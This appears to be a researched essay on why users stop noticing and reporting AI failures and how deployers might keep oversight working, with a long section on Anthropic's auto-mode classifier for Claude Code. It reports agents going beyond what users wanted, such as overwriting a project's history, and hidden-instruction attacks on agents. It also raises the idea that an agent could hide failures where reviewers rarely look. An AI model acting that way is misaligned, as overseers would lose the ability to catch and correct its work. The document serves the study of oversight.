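Users don't rate most of what they see. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used the company's internal coding assistant. The developers sent it about 36,000 messages and could rate each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They rated about 200 replies, or 0.6%, spread over 2% of conversations. That is roughly one rating for every two developers, even though the sample left out people who had made ten or fewer requests.

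An older research chatbot got more ratings. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that in 2022, *BlenderBot 3*'s users gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of its messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%, and that 31% of users rated something. At Meta, only about 0.1% of the newer chatbot's messages received a heart. These figures are not evidence of a decline over the years, because people trying out a research project may expect to give feedback, developers at work want to finish a task, and a heart is only one kind of reaction.

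People say they give feedback far more often than appears in usage logs. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Among those who had used the thumbs buttons, 53.3% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. The survey targeted people who gave feedback, so this rate should be higher than average. Still, the gap resembles the one between how often people say they click on a chatbot's sources and how often they do so in browsing records.

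In the same survey, daily users were more likely than others to have used the thumbs buttons, but the association was weak. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day has also had more chances to press a button at least once, so this does not show that experience makes people report more.

With so few ratings, a handful of people can change the total. If 40 of a company's 100 monthly reports come from a small group of demanding users and that group leaves, the count falls to 60 even though everyone who stayed reports as often as before. Nam and colleagues found weak evidence of such departures. Developers whose messages were more negative in one four-week period were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next. The correlation was only 0.15, and people stop using a tool for many reasons.

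### Corrections inside the conversation

Users often respond to a bad answer by telling the chatbot to fix it. The Google developers did this much more often than they pressed a rating button. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of each message that followed a reply. It classified about 7% of all messages as negative and 1% as positive. Together, these were more than 13 times as common as ratings. The classifier agreed with human readers in 75% of the cases they checked.

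Other estimates vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations that found feedback in 3.89% of them, much of it as vague as "wrong". But in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled about 100 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the users' later messages, nearly all of it negative.

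Liu and colleagues defined negative feedback broadly, counting rephrased requests and questions asking for missing detail. Long conversations are also a biased sample, because people who get a good answer straight away often leave. Automatic counts, by contrast, tend to be too low. When Liu and colleagues asked a language model to find the feedback in these conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that the human readers had marked.

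Users intervene when they correct a system's mistake, and that may be all they need to do. The correction serves as a report only if the company looks for it. If people press the thumbs-down button less often after a few months, they may have stopped noticing errors, or they may have learned that rephrasing the request is quicker. A company could check by tracking corrections along with ratings. If thumbs-down ratings became less frequent while corrections held steady on tasks of similar difficulty, users would probably still be noticing the errors they used to notice.

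Neither measure detects failures that users miss. As Nam and colleagues point out, a developer may be happy with an answer that is plausible but subtly wrong, or annoyed by a correct one. Praise can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, apparently because some users thanked the chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused.

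### Why people keep failures to themselves

Some people don't report failures because they don't know they can, rather than because they have grown tired of reporting. Of the 78 people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had never used ChatGPT's feedback features, 34.6% said they were unaware of them, the most common reason given.

Other users find reporting too much work. *FeedAIde* (2026) tested an app's feedback tools, and one participant rated the ordinary text box low because "I have to think a lot to formulate an issue report". Participants preferred a version that suggested what the problem might be and asked follow-up questions, even though its suggestions matched what they meant only about 30% of the time. The study tested people's first reactions to the tool, so the questions might become a nuisance later.

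Users who report failures also seldom learn whether their reports achieved anything. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that only 11.2% of the 152 people who sent written feedback received any follow-up from OpenAI. Nearly half neither agreed nor disagreed that their reason for writing had been addressed. Someone who stops after several unanswered reports has reasonably concluded from experience that reporting does little, which is different from habituation.

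Even a successful report mostly helps other people. Suppose that writing a report takes three minutes, that one report in 50 leads to a fix, and that a fix saves each of 10,000 users one minute. The average report then saves users 200 minutes in total, far more than it took to write, but it saves the person who wrote it only 1.2 seconds. Many people will still report failures out of annoyance or goodwill, and Cooper and Zafiroglu's respondents most often gave contributing to AI development as their main reason. But such goodwill may be strongest when a product is new.

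Users can report a wrong answer only if they know it was wrong. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and identified four barriers to good feedback, including difficulty verifying answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes two experiments in which an assistant argued for a position, sometimes a false one. When participants received feedback after each conversation, how much the assistant persuaded them depended on how helpful it had been before.

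Without that feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. Participants' confidence moved towards the assistant's position by 46 percentage points if it had been helpful, 43 if its record was mixed and 45 if it had been unhelpful. The direct comparison between the two experiments was not statistically significant, so it is uncertain how much the feedback mattered. But if people can't tell when an assistant is unreliable, they are unlikely to report it.

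Users sometimes discover a chatbot's failure only after they would normally have rated the conversation. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, asked eight people to rate chatbot conversations immediately and again after doing something related, such as booking a trip. Of 182 conversations, 71 received a second rating. When people changed their rating for trust, they mostly lowered it, often because they had since checked other sources. Few users would return to an old conversation to change a thumbs-up without a reminder, and ChatGPT's interface in 2023 did not let them change it.

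### What Tesla owners told the regulator

Car owners in the United States can complain to the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, as well as to the manufacturer. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving after reports that it had driven through red lights or into the wrong lane. The investigation covers about 2.9 million cars.

By early December 2025, NHTSA had counted at least 80 such violations, from 62 complaints, 14 reports submitted by Tesla and four media reports. The complaints were especially useful because Tesla must report only certain crashes, whereas drivers can also complain when the car runs a red light without hitting anyone. Several of the incidents had happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla took action to fix the problem. A driver who saw only one of these incidents could have put it down to chance.

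But the complaints are a poor measure of how often Full Self-Driving breaks the law. The 62 complaints amount to about one for every 46,000 cars, and many owners of those cars may rarely use the software. The count had grown from 58 reports of all kinds in October. The increase could come from new violations, or from news coverage of the investigation, which may have prompted owners to report incidents from months earlier.

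The drivers who complain are the ones who were paying attention, so complaints could fall just because fewer drivers were paying attention. To look for such a drop, the regulator would need Tesla's records of miles driven with the software and how long each owner had used it.

In December 2025 the investigation was still a preliminary evaluation. At the end of that stage, NHTSA either closes a case or moves it to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall.

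### The Weber effect in drug safety

Drug regulators have collected reports of suspected side effects for decades, so they have a much longer record of how reporting changes over a product's life. In 1984, J. C. P. Weber reported that British reports about anti-inflammatory drugs rose until about the end of a drug's second year on the market and then declined, even though doctors were not prescribing it less. Researchers call this the Weber effect.

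If the Weber effect were a general rule, it would suggest that AI companies should expect a similar decline in reports. *Replication of the Weber effect using postmarketing adverse event reports voluntarily submitted to the FDA* (Hartnell and Wilson, 2004) found the pattern again in American data, but for the same class of drugs. Later research on other drugs mostly did not find it. Hoffman and colleagues (2014) examined 62 drugs that US regulators approved between 2006 and 2010, and most did not follow Weber's curve. Modgill, Dormegny and Lewis (2020) studied specialist medicines and found that reports rose with the number of patients taking them.

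That last result is what the reporting formula predicts if only the number of uses changes. It also shows why a curve of raw reports is hard to interpret. If enough new patients start taking the drug, the count can keep rising even while each patient or doctor becomes less likely to report.

Where reports do decline, doctors may have good reasons. Britain asks them to report every suspected reaction to a new drug, but only serious reactions to most established drugs. A doctor who follows these instructions will report less as a drug gets older. Doctors may also see little point in reporting a rash that is already listed on the leaflet. AI users may likewise see little point in reporting known faults, such as a chatbot's tendency to invent references.

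Drug reporting is only a loose guide to how people report AI failures. Many drug reports come from professionals, and manufacturers have to pass on those they receive. A drug also stays chemically the same for years, while a chatbot may change several times in a month. Each update could introduce new faults and give people another reason to pay attention, so reports seem unlikely to rise and fall just once over the life of an AI product.

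### The missing study of the same users

The closest evidence on how the same people's feedback changes over time comes from experiments in which people train a game-playing program by telling it when it does well or badly. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), trainers gave more feedback at first and then dramatically less. But the program was learning throughout, so they may have had less to correct. Unlike ordinary users, the trainers had also agreed to give feedback as their task.

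Gebreegziabher and colleagues followed the same eight people for two weeks. Because a pop-up asked for each rating, the study can show how opinions change but not whether anyone would have volunteered them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues had a year of feedback from Claude users, in which potentially harmful conversations became more common. They warn that the mix of people giving feedback may have changed during the year. The same problem makes any company's overall count hard to interpret.

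Researchers could use existing logs to get a first answer on whether users keep reporting failures. Nam and colleagues had nine weeks of data on the same developers but did not report how ratings changed from week to week. If the rate had halved midway, roughly 133 of the approximately 200 ratings would fall in the first half and 67 in the second. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, unless a few prolific people gave most of the ratings. A 10% decline would be too small to detect in a sample of this size.

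Large chatbot companies have enough data to detect much smaller changes. They could compare new and experienced users of the same version of the model in the same week, and have independent graders identify errors in a random sample of the answers. They could then calculate what share of those errors users responded to with a rating, a correction or a written report, and whether that share fell as the same people gained experience.

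## Ways to keep users attentive

People miss fewer rare problems when someone plants extra ones, and they check a system more closely if it has failed during their training. But the evidence for both comes mostly from airports and laboratories, and less from people using AI for their own purposes. Other measures, such as rotating code reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals, are still proposals.

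| Measure | How it should help | Main evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted failures | Failures seem less rare, so people look for them | Airport records and laboratory searches | Time spent on fakes, and sometimes more false alarms |
| Training that includes failures | People learn how the system goes wrong | Small laboratory simulations | Training time for each kind of failure |
| Deliberate friction | People think before they accept an answer | Mixed results in visual search | Delay and annoyance |
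| Fewer, more informative requests | Attention goes to the decisions that matter | Indirect and mixed | Some actions go ahead without review |
| Rotating reviewers | Each person gets rest or less repetition | Airport practice; a proposal for code review | Reviewers know the work less well |
| Auditing runs of approvals | Someone rechecks possible reflexive approvals | A proposal | A second reviewer's time, and closer surveillance |

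### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

Baggage screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, so many airports add fake ones to the X-ray images they check. The software, called threat image projection, inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other banned item into the image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the image of the bag again with the fake item removed.

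Airports also use the fakes to measure performance. Under EU rules, screeners who catch too few must retrain and pass a test before they return to work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

The scores reflect how well people find real items. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million fakes shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the scores with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a smaller share than they found of the fakes. The scores are therefore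 better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would catch.

Some fakes are easy to spot because they look wrong. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), screeners rated 600 fakes and considered 34% unrealistic, for example because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lay on top of a small purse. The effect on scores seems modest, since the researchers estimated that screeners would miss 12.8% of fakes instead of 11.7% if the badly aligned ones were removed.

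It is harder to show that the fakes make screeners better at finding real threats. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports without it, and in which screeners found the work more engaging. The airports may have differed in other ways, and US performance data are classified. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners caught a growing share of the fakes over the four years, but part of that improvement may have come from recognising pictures they had seen before.

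Laboratory experiments give clearer evidence of a benefit but also show its limits. In one by Becker and colleagues, 81 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Planting extra targets raised the share of unplanted targets they found from 68.7% to 74.4%, with no increase in false alarms. But in an earlier experiment, when every planted target was of one kind, people got no better at finding the other kind. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at items resembling the targets planted most often, which may explain the result. If a deployer planted only commands that delete files, users might get better at spotting deletions but not commands that leak passwords.

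Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got a less encouraging result when they compared two ways of using the same amount of labour. In one, two people searched every image for a simulated tumour, and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image and spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a simulated tumour. The extra images led people to find more of the simulated tumours but also to report more where there were none, and there was no convincing evidence that people got better at telling the difference.

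That is a demanding comparison, because most users of coding agents have no second reviewer. Extra false alarms may also matter less for an agent than in cancer screening, because refusing a harmless command usually wastes only a minute, while a false alarm about a tumour can frighten a patient and lead to more tests.

A larger problem is that the laboratories planted far more targets than airports do. Planting raised the share of images containing a target from 10% to 25% in Becker and colleagues' first experiment, and from 4% to 44% in Chen and Howe's. Airports plant fakes in only a few bags per hundred, and users would not tolerate a coding agent that faked a quarter of its approval prompts. The laboratory gains may therefore be much larger than any deployer could get.

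### What planted failures for agents would need

**Harmlessness.** Approval prompts suit planted failures well because the action has not happened yet. In Anthropic's experiment, the dangerous command never ran. After the test, the system must show the user the real request, as airport scanners show screeners the real bag. A planted bug in a pull request is riskier because the deployer must make sure nobody merges it into the product. A false chatbot answer is riskier still, because the user may act on it or repeat it before learning that it was a test. Nobody could safely make a real car swerve as a test.

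**Disclosure.** Secrecy about the programme seems unnecessary. Airport screeners know that some threats are fake, and Chen and Howe told participants exactly why the extra targets were there. Users would need to know that some prompts are tests, but not which ones.

Buser and colleagues found that it takes an average of 214 fakes per screener to reach the reliability they recommend for decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining. If that figure held for a programmer who answers 100 prompts a day, and a realistic rate is one planted prompt in 100, a fair assessment would take 214 working days, and the programmer's habits might change in that time. A deployer with 1,000 such users would collect 1,000 results a day, so it could detect a general decline in attention long before it could identify a careless individual.

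Even if few prompts are planted, nearly all the ones a user catches may be fakes. If one prompt in 100 is planted and one in 10,000 is really dangerous, a user who catches both equally well will find 100 fakes for each real danger. This is harmless as long as the user refuses both. But Buser and colleagues warn that baggage screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake. A programmer could likewise assume that the real request following a test is safe.

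Screeners are employees who know their job includes tests, but a customer who discovers that an agent has shown them a fake error may feel tricked or start to doubt the agent's real work. Telling the customer immediately and clearly that the error was a test should help. It also seems to make the tests more useful. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, people got better at finding the less frequently planted target only if they received feedback.

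### Training people on failures

Warning people that a system can fail is much less effective than letting them see it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 23 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred and recommended a diagnosis and repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for one group and worked perfectly for the other.

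In the test later that day, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% (about eight people) failed to notice in time, compared with 18% (about two people) of those who had experienced misses. The students who had experienced misses had also checked more often while the aid was working well, making 19 requests for information per minute compared with 14 for the warned group.

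When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, similar shares of the groups failed to notice (22% and 18%). The warned group had evidently learned much the same lesson from a single failure during the test. Training lets people learn it before a failure does any damage.

The students learned only a narrow lesson, however. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the information they needed to prove it wrong. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training. People who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more carefully, but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. A programmer who has seen an agent invent a function may likewise be no quicker to notice that it has skipped a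 test.

*Misuse of automation*, a later study by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, varied how long people used an aid before it failed and whether the failure was their first or second. Failures affected people more strongly than good experience did. This is encouraging, since occasional failures in training are enough to affect users, even when the system is reliable.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic and concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments do not really contradict this, because training made people check more, which is far from ensuring that they reject every wrong answer. Bahner and colleagues also tested people within hours of the training, so their result is weak evidence about an agent's users three months later. Planted failures could serve as refresher training if they covered the kinds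 of mistake the agent makes.

### Making users stop and think

Deliberate friction means making the user do some mental work before accepting a system's output. Mitchell and colleagues list several forms. A user might record their own answer before seeing the AI's, or choose whether to see it. An agent might ask the user "What evidence would change your mind?" before a high-stakes action, or offer several options instead of one to accept or reject.

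Users may be more likely to notice a chatbot's errors if they commit to their own answer first. Someone who has estimated a cost at £4,000 will probably question a chatbot's figure of £40,000, whereas someone with no figure in mind may accept it. But this requires users to do part of the task they wanted to hand over, which could be reasonable for a medical dose but excessive for a restaurant booking.

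Research on visual search suggests that making people slow down is not enough to stop them from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing slower responses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. In Chen and Howe's first experiment, the initial searchers had to confirm or change every answer, and they made a change only 2.8% of the time. Confirmation can catch an accidental response, but it does little for a person who has looked and seen nothing wrong.

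Making people choose a specific item looked more promising, but it may not improve their final decision. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of deciding whether a target was there. They no longer missed more targets when targets were rare. In a follow-up by other researchers, the problem returned when people picked an item and then judged whether it was the target. An agent could similarly ask users to choose the riskiest of ten planned actions. They would have to read the list, but they might still approve the riskiest action when they should reject it.

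Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people tend to like a system less when it reduces their overreliance on it. A company that judged forms of friction by satisfaction ratings might therefore remove the most effective ones.

Users can also get used to the friction. Drivers of partly automated Teslas learned within a month how little they had to do to silence a reminder, and a programmer who must justify every approval could paste in "looks fine" each time. A deployer could detect this by checking, after a few weeks, whether users' reasons still mention anything specific to the request. Limiting friction to rare, serious actions should make users adapt more slowly, because they would get less practice at getting past it.

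### Fewer requests, rotation and audits

Someone with ten minutes a day for approvals can give two seconds to each of 300 prompts or a minute to each of ten. Mitchell and colleagues recommend setting limits within which an agent may act freely, and letting it finish a logical unit of work before showing the user all the changes together. Related changes are easier to judge together, but the agent has already made them by the time the user sees them, so this kind of review suits work that the user can undo.

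Yan's experiment with rules set in advance showed that users do not necessarily answer requests better when they get fewer of them. Each remaining request has to give the user a real chance of spotting a problem, for example by showing which files a command would change and whether the user could restore them.

Airports rotate screeners because they expect attention to fade during a shift. The EU lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, reports that performance on monitoring tasks often falls within 30 minutes. One airport study it describes found that performance dropped after ten minutes when the workload was high.

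Yu and colleagues propose rotation for a different reason, to stop any one person from reviewing too large a share of agents' pull requests, but they did not test it. If reviewers become more lenient with each review, sharing the work among four people means that each takes four times as long to become equally lenient. That only postpones the problem, unless time away restores their attention. The new reviewers may also know less about the code, which would make silent failures harder to find. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between work with and without AI, which might preserve their skills and give them rest.

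Yu and colleagues also propose "streak audits", in which a second person inspects the work after one reviewer has approved many changes in a row. A streak is more suspicious when reviewers normally approve less often. If approvals were independent, someone who approves 97% of an agent's prompts would have a 22% chance of approving any given 50 in a row, even if they read every one. The most experienced code reviewers in Yu and colleagues' data, who approved in 42.4% of reviews, would have about a one in 5,000 chance of approving any given ten in a row. Real streaks will be more common than that because easy changes often arrive together.

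A streak of approvals is therefore a reason to look again, but not proof of carelessness. Reviewers who know about the rule could also break their streaks with an occasional pointless objection. Rechecking a random sample of approvals would be harder to game, and would show how many faults had got through. Yu and colleagues also propose a dashboard that shows reviewers their own approval rate beside the defects found later. This would give them feedback that most open-source reviewers lack. Similar feedback may explain why the programmers in the planted-defect experiment improved.

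Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people spend less time on reviews, disagree less often or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data to judge staff, and that people may start working to score well on the measurements. An employer could reduce these risks by using the results only to schedule breaks or improve the prompts.

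### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer": using agents weakens the judgement, awareness and skill that people need to supervise them. They also fear a feedback loop in which tired users approve work they have barely read, companies treat those approvals as signs of success, and training on the approvals produces agents whose plans are smoother and easier to approve. An agent that could predict what users rarely inspect might even hide its failures there.

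They conclude that users cannot fix this alone. Developers should build products that help users stay attentive, with well-placed friction and clear decisions. Deployers should provide training and breaks, stop rewarding sheer output, and avoid assigning oversight to people who benefit when the agent's work is approved.

The practical advice is easier to defend than the slogan. Some of the evidence for cognitive decline comes from people's own accounts and an early brain-recording study of essay writing with AI. Neither measures how well people supervise agents. Overseers can also improve. The airport screeners caught more fakes after years on the job, and the programmers found more silent defects in their second round. Both groups got regular or explicit feedback on what they had missed, which most users of agents do not get. The feedback loop is also plausible, because thumbs-up ratings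 contributed to ChatGPT's flattery, but Mitchell and colleagues do not show that approvals from tired users produce it.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as the work unfolds, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. That is a good reason not to wait for users to adapt unaided, though the programmers' improvement suggests that feedback could help users adapt faster.

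### When a prompt does not deserve attention

A harder objection is that users are often right to ignore prompts. Suppose that reading a prompt properly takes 18 seconds longer than clicking "approve", that one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, and that careful reading catches half of the dangerous ones. Users would then spend an extra 100 hours reading 20,000 prompts to prevent one dangerous action. That is worthwhile only if the average dangerous action would take more than 100 hours to put right. Leaking a customer database would easily take that long, but deleting a folder with a recent backup would not. A deployer that pushed users to read everything would waste a great deal of their time and might drive them to auto-approve.

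Mitchell and colleagues accept much of this, since they describe expert attention as scarce and want to save it for decisions that need human judgement. On that view, deployers should remove prompts that do not deserve attention rather than train users to attend to them. But users' inattention is not always sensible, because other people may bear most of the loss, as when a leak harms a company's customers.

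The objection also assumes that someone can tell which prompts are routine before reading them. Users cannot tell from the one-line request to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, whether it is routine. If the deployer can examine the file and flag the dangerous version, users can safely ignore most of the other prompts, but if it cannot, asking users to pay closer attention to that one line will not help much.

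## Ways to depend less on users' attention

A deployer can assume that users will notice less over time and add another safeguard to catch what they miss. For coding agents, an automated check now does much of what approval prompts were meant to do, and in Anthropic's test it stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. The check isn't meant to detect ordinary mistakes in the agent's work, though, so users still have to find those.

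### Counting the failures that escape

The number of failures that get past users is

escapes = failures × (1 − detection rate)

where the detection rate is the share of failures that users catch in time. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 dangerous actions. If users' detection rate falls from 17% to 5%, as it did among Anthropic's testers, escapes rise from 830 to 950. If it falls from 90% to 50%, escapes rise from 100 to 500.

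The first deployer never had much oversight, so its risk grew by only about a seventh, while the second deployer's grew fivefold. Users who catch only 17% of failures have little oversight to lose. Habituation therefore does the most damage when users start out as good overseers, and those are the users a deployer has most reason to rely on.

A risk estimate should use the detection rate that the deployer expects after months of use, not the rate at launch. If nobody has measured that later rate, for example by planting failures, the deployer can calculate how many failures users would miss at several detection rates, including zero, and check whether the result is still acceptable.

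Counting silent and visible failures separately also helps, because a small change in the overall detection rate can hide a large drop for silent failures. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 failures are visible and users catch 95% of them, but only 30% of the 200 silent ones. Users then catch 82% of all failures. If their detection of silent failures drops to 10%, the overall rate falls only to 78%, but users now miss 180 silent failures instead of 140. If silent failures do more harm, the deployer should weight them more heavily.

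A more reliable system can make up for lost attention. If users catch 90% of 1,000 dangerous actions, they let 100 through. If an update then cuts the number of dangerous actions to 200, users who catch only half of them still let 100 through.

### Anthropic's automated check

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced that it would extend this default to most of its other Claude apps. Auto mode is a form of auto-approve in which a second AI model, called a classifier, checks the riskier actions before they happen.

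In March, Anthropic described how an earlier version worked. The agent could read files, and edit files inside the project, without any check. Most other actions, such as shell commands, went to the classifier, which first made a quick decision to allow or block the action, leaning towards blocking. If it chose to block, it reasoned through the case before making a final decision. The classifier saw the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent could not use them to get an action approved.

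When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the ordinary approval prompts come back. Auto mode also ignores allow-rules as broad as "any Python script", which would otherwise let dangerous commands skip the classifier.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The classifier's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

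The evidence from real work is less clear. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people may choose manual approval for riskier work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes doing this when working on live systems. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both kinds of oversight worked equally well.

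The classifier also did worse on real cases in March than on the test commands in August. Anthropic had collected 52 actions in which an agent went beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR", for instance, has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

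Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Its miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. Those attacks were deliberately hard, so 7% is not an estimate of its miss rate in ordinary use.

Another test shows how easily a check can be credited with protection that comes from something else. The firm Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agents read. With auto mode on, none of its 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded, but only 0.09% succeeded on average even with all permission checks bypassed. The models were already ignoring nearly all of these instructions, so we can learn little from the test about how much protection auto mode adds.

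Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems customers depend on. The escape calculation supports this advice. Of 1,000 dangerous commands like those in the test, the classifier would let about 110 through and the average tester about 864. A careful reviewer who caught 90% would let 100 through, so handing the review to the classifier would not reduce the number missed.

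The advice still relies on users' attention when it matters most. Someone who reviews an agent's actions twice a month may be out of practice, but is much less likely to stop noticing the requests than someone who sees 100 a day.

### Whether the check and the user miss the same things

If the classifier and the user made unrelated mistakes, each would catch many of the failures that the other missed. In Anthropic's experiment the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The other two figures follow from the totals:

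| | Testers refused | Testers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The classifier allowed 116 commands. If its mistakes were unrelated to the testers', we would expect the testers to have refused 13.6% of those commands, or about 16. They refused six, which would rarely happen by chance. Some of the commands probably looked more innocent than others, so both the classifier and the testers missed them.

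Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If users are as inattentive as these testers, very little protection is lost when they stop answering prompts. Someone who read the prompts carefully might have caught some of the 110 commands that got past both, but the experiment can't show how many.

Because of this overlap, a deployer who also relies on user reports to measure an automated check is likely to underestimate its miss rate, since the failures that are hardest for people to see may also be hard for the check to detect. The classifier blocked 137 of the 143 commands that the testers caught (96%), which would suggest a miss rate of 4%, but its actual miss rate was 11%.

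Many failures fall outside what the classifier checks for. In the March design, the agent's edits inside the project skipped the classifier, and code that ignores refunds is not a dangerous command anyway. Users still have to find such mistakes, so it matters a lot if auto mode leads them to watch less.

It probably does, at least while the agent is working. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when needed. The engineer once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health said employees no longer "have to monitor their agents for hours on end".

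These are satisfied customers whom Anthropic chose to feature, but their accounts show that review after the work is done replaces the prompts. If the agent misunderstood the task at 10:15 p.m., the engineer's first chance to find out is the next morning's review. Anthropic says that auto mode users on its business plans produce about 25% more pull requests. That may be because more productive teams are the ones that adopt auto mode, but either way somebody has to read the extra code.

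Removing the prompts could also leave users with more attention for that review. A deployer could test this by randomly assigning users to prompts or auto mode, planting silent defects in both groups' work, and comparing how many each group finds.

The classifier's mistakes could also get users into a new habit of granting permission without looking. In March it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, or 40 in every 10,000. If there were also ten dangerous actions for every 10,000 ordinary ones, and it caught eight, five out of six blocks would be false alarms. When the agent asked users for permission after a block, they would usually be right to grant it, and might stop checking. But these requests would be much rarer than the old prompts, so the habit should take longer to form.

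### Agents that stop to ask

An agent that stops when it is unsure doesn't need the user to notice anything. Anthropic found in its February usage data that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

Of the times Claude Code stopped work, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request and 11% to get approval before acting. A choice between approaches may be harder to answer without thinking than an approval prompt. If an agent asks whether refunds should reduce the monthly total or appear separately, the user can't just say "yes" and has to think about how to treat refunds.

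Relying on the agent to stop and ask questions depends on it recognising its own uncertainty. An agent that has confidently misread the request will carry on. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. A deployer could test for both problems by giving an agent some tasks that lack an essential detail and others that include everything it needs, then counting how often it asks in each case.

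A system that stops to ask for help also needs a correct answer. In Austin, a Waymo car stopped at the right moment and asked a remote assistant about a school bus, but the assistant's answer was wrong and the car followed it.

### Logs, audits and outside tests

Usage logs record what agents do whether or not anyone is watching. The Garner Health manager told Vorwerck that letting staff build their own agent workflows without such automatic records, called telemetry, "would be very dangerous". A deployer can search the logs for actions that no user complained about, such as deletions outside the project or uploads to unfamiliar sites.

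The organisation using an agent may be better placed to keep these logs than the company that made the model. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests to its public API belong to the same task. It might see an agent read a customer list and an agent send an email, but not know that the same agent did both.

A deployer can't tell from logs whether the work was right, but it can pay reviewers to examine a random sample of finished work, including work that users accepted without complaint. Suppose users accept 10,000 pull requests in a month and 2% of them contain a serious defect. An audit of 500 would find about ten of the 200 defects if the auditors missed nothing. The other 190 would remain, so the audit can't replace users who catch defects as they work. But the deployer could estimate from it that about 2% of accepted pull requests are defective, which it couldn't learn by counting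 complaints.

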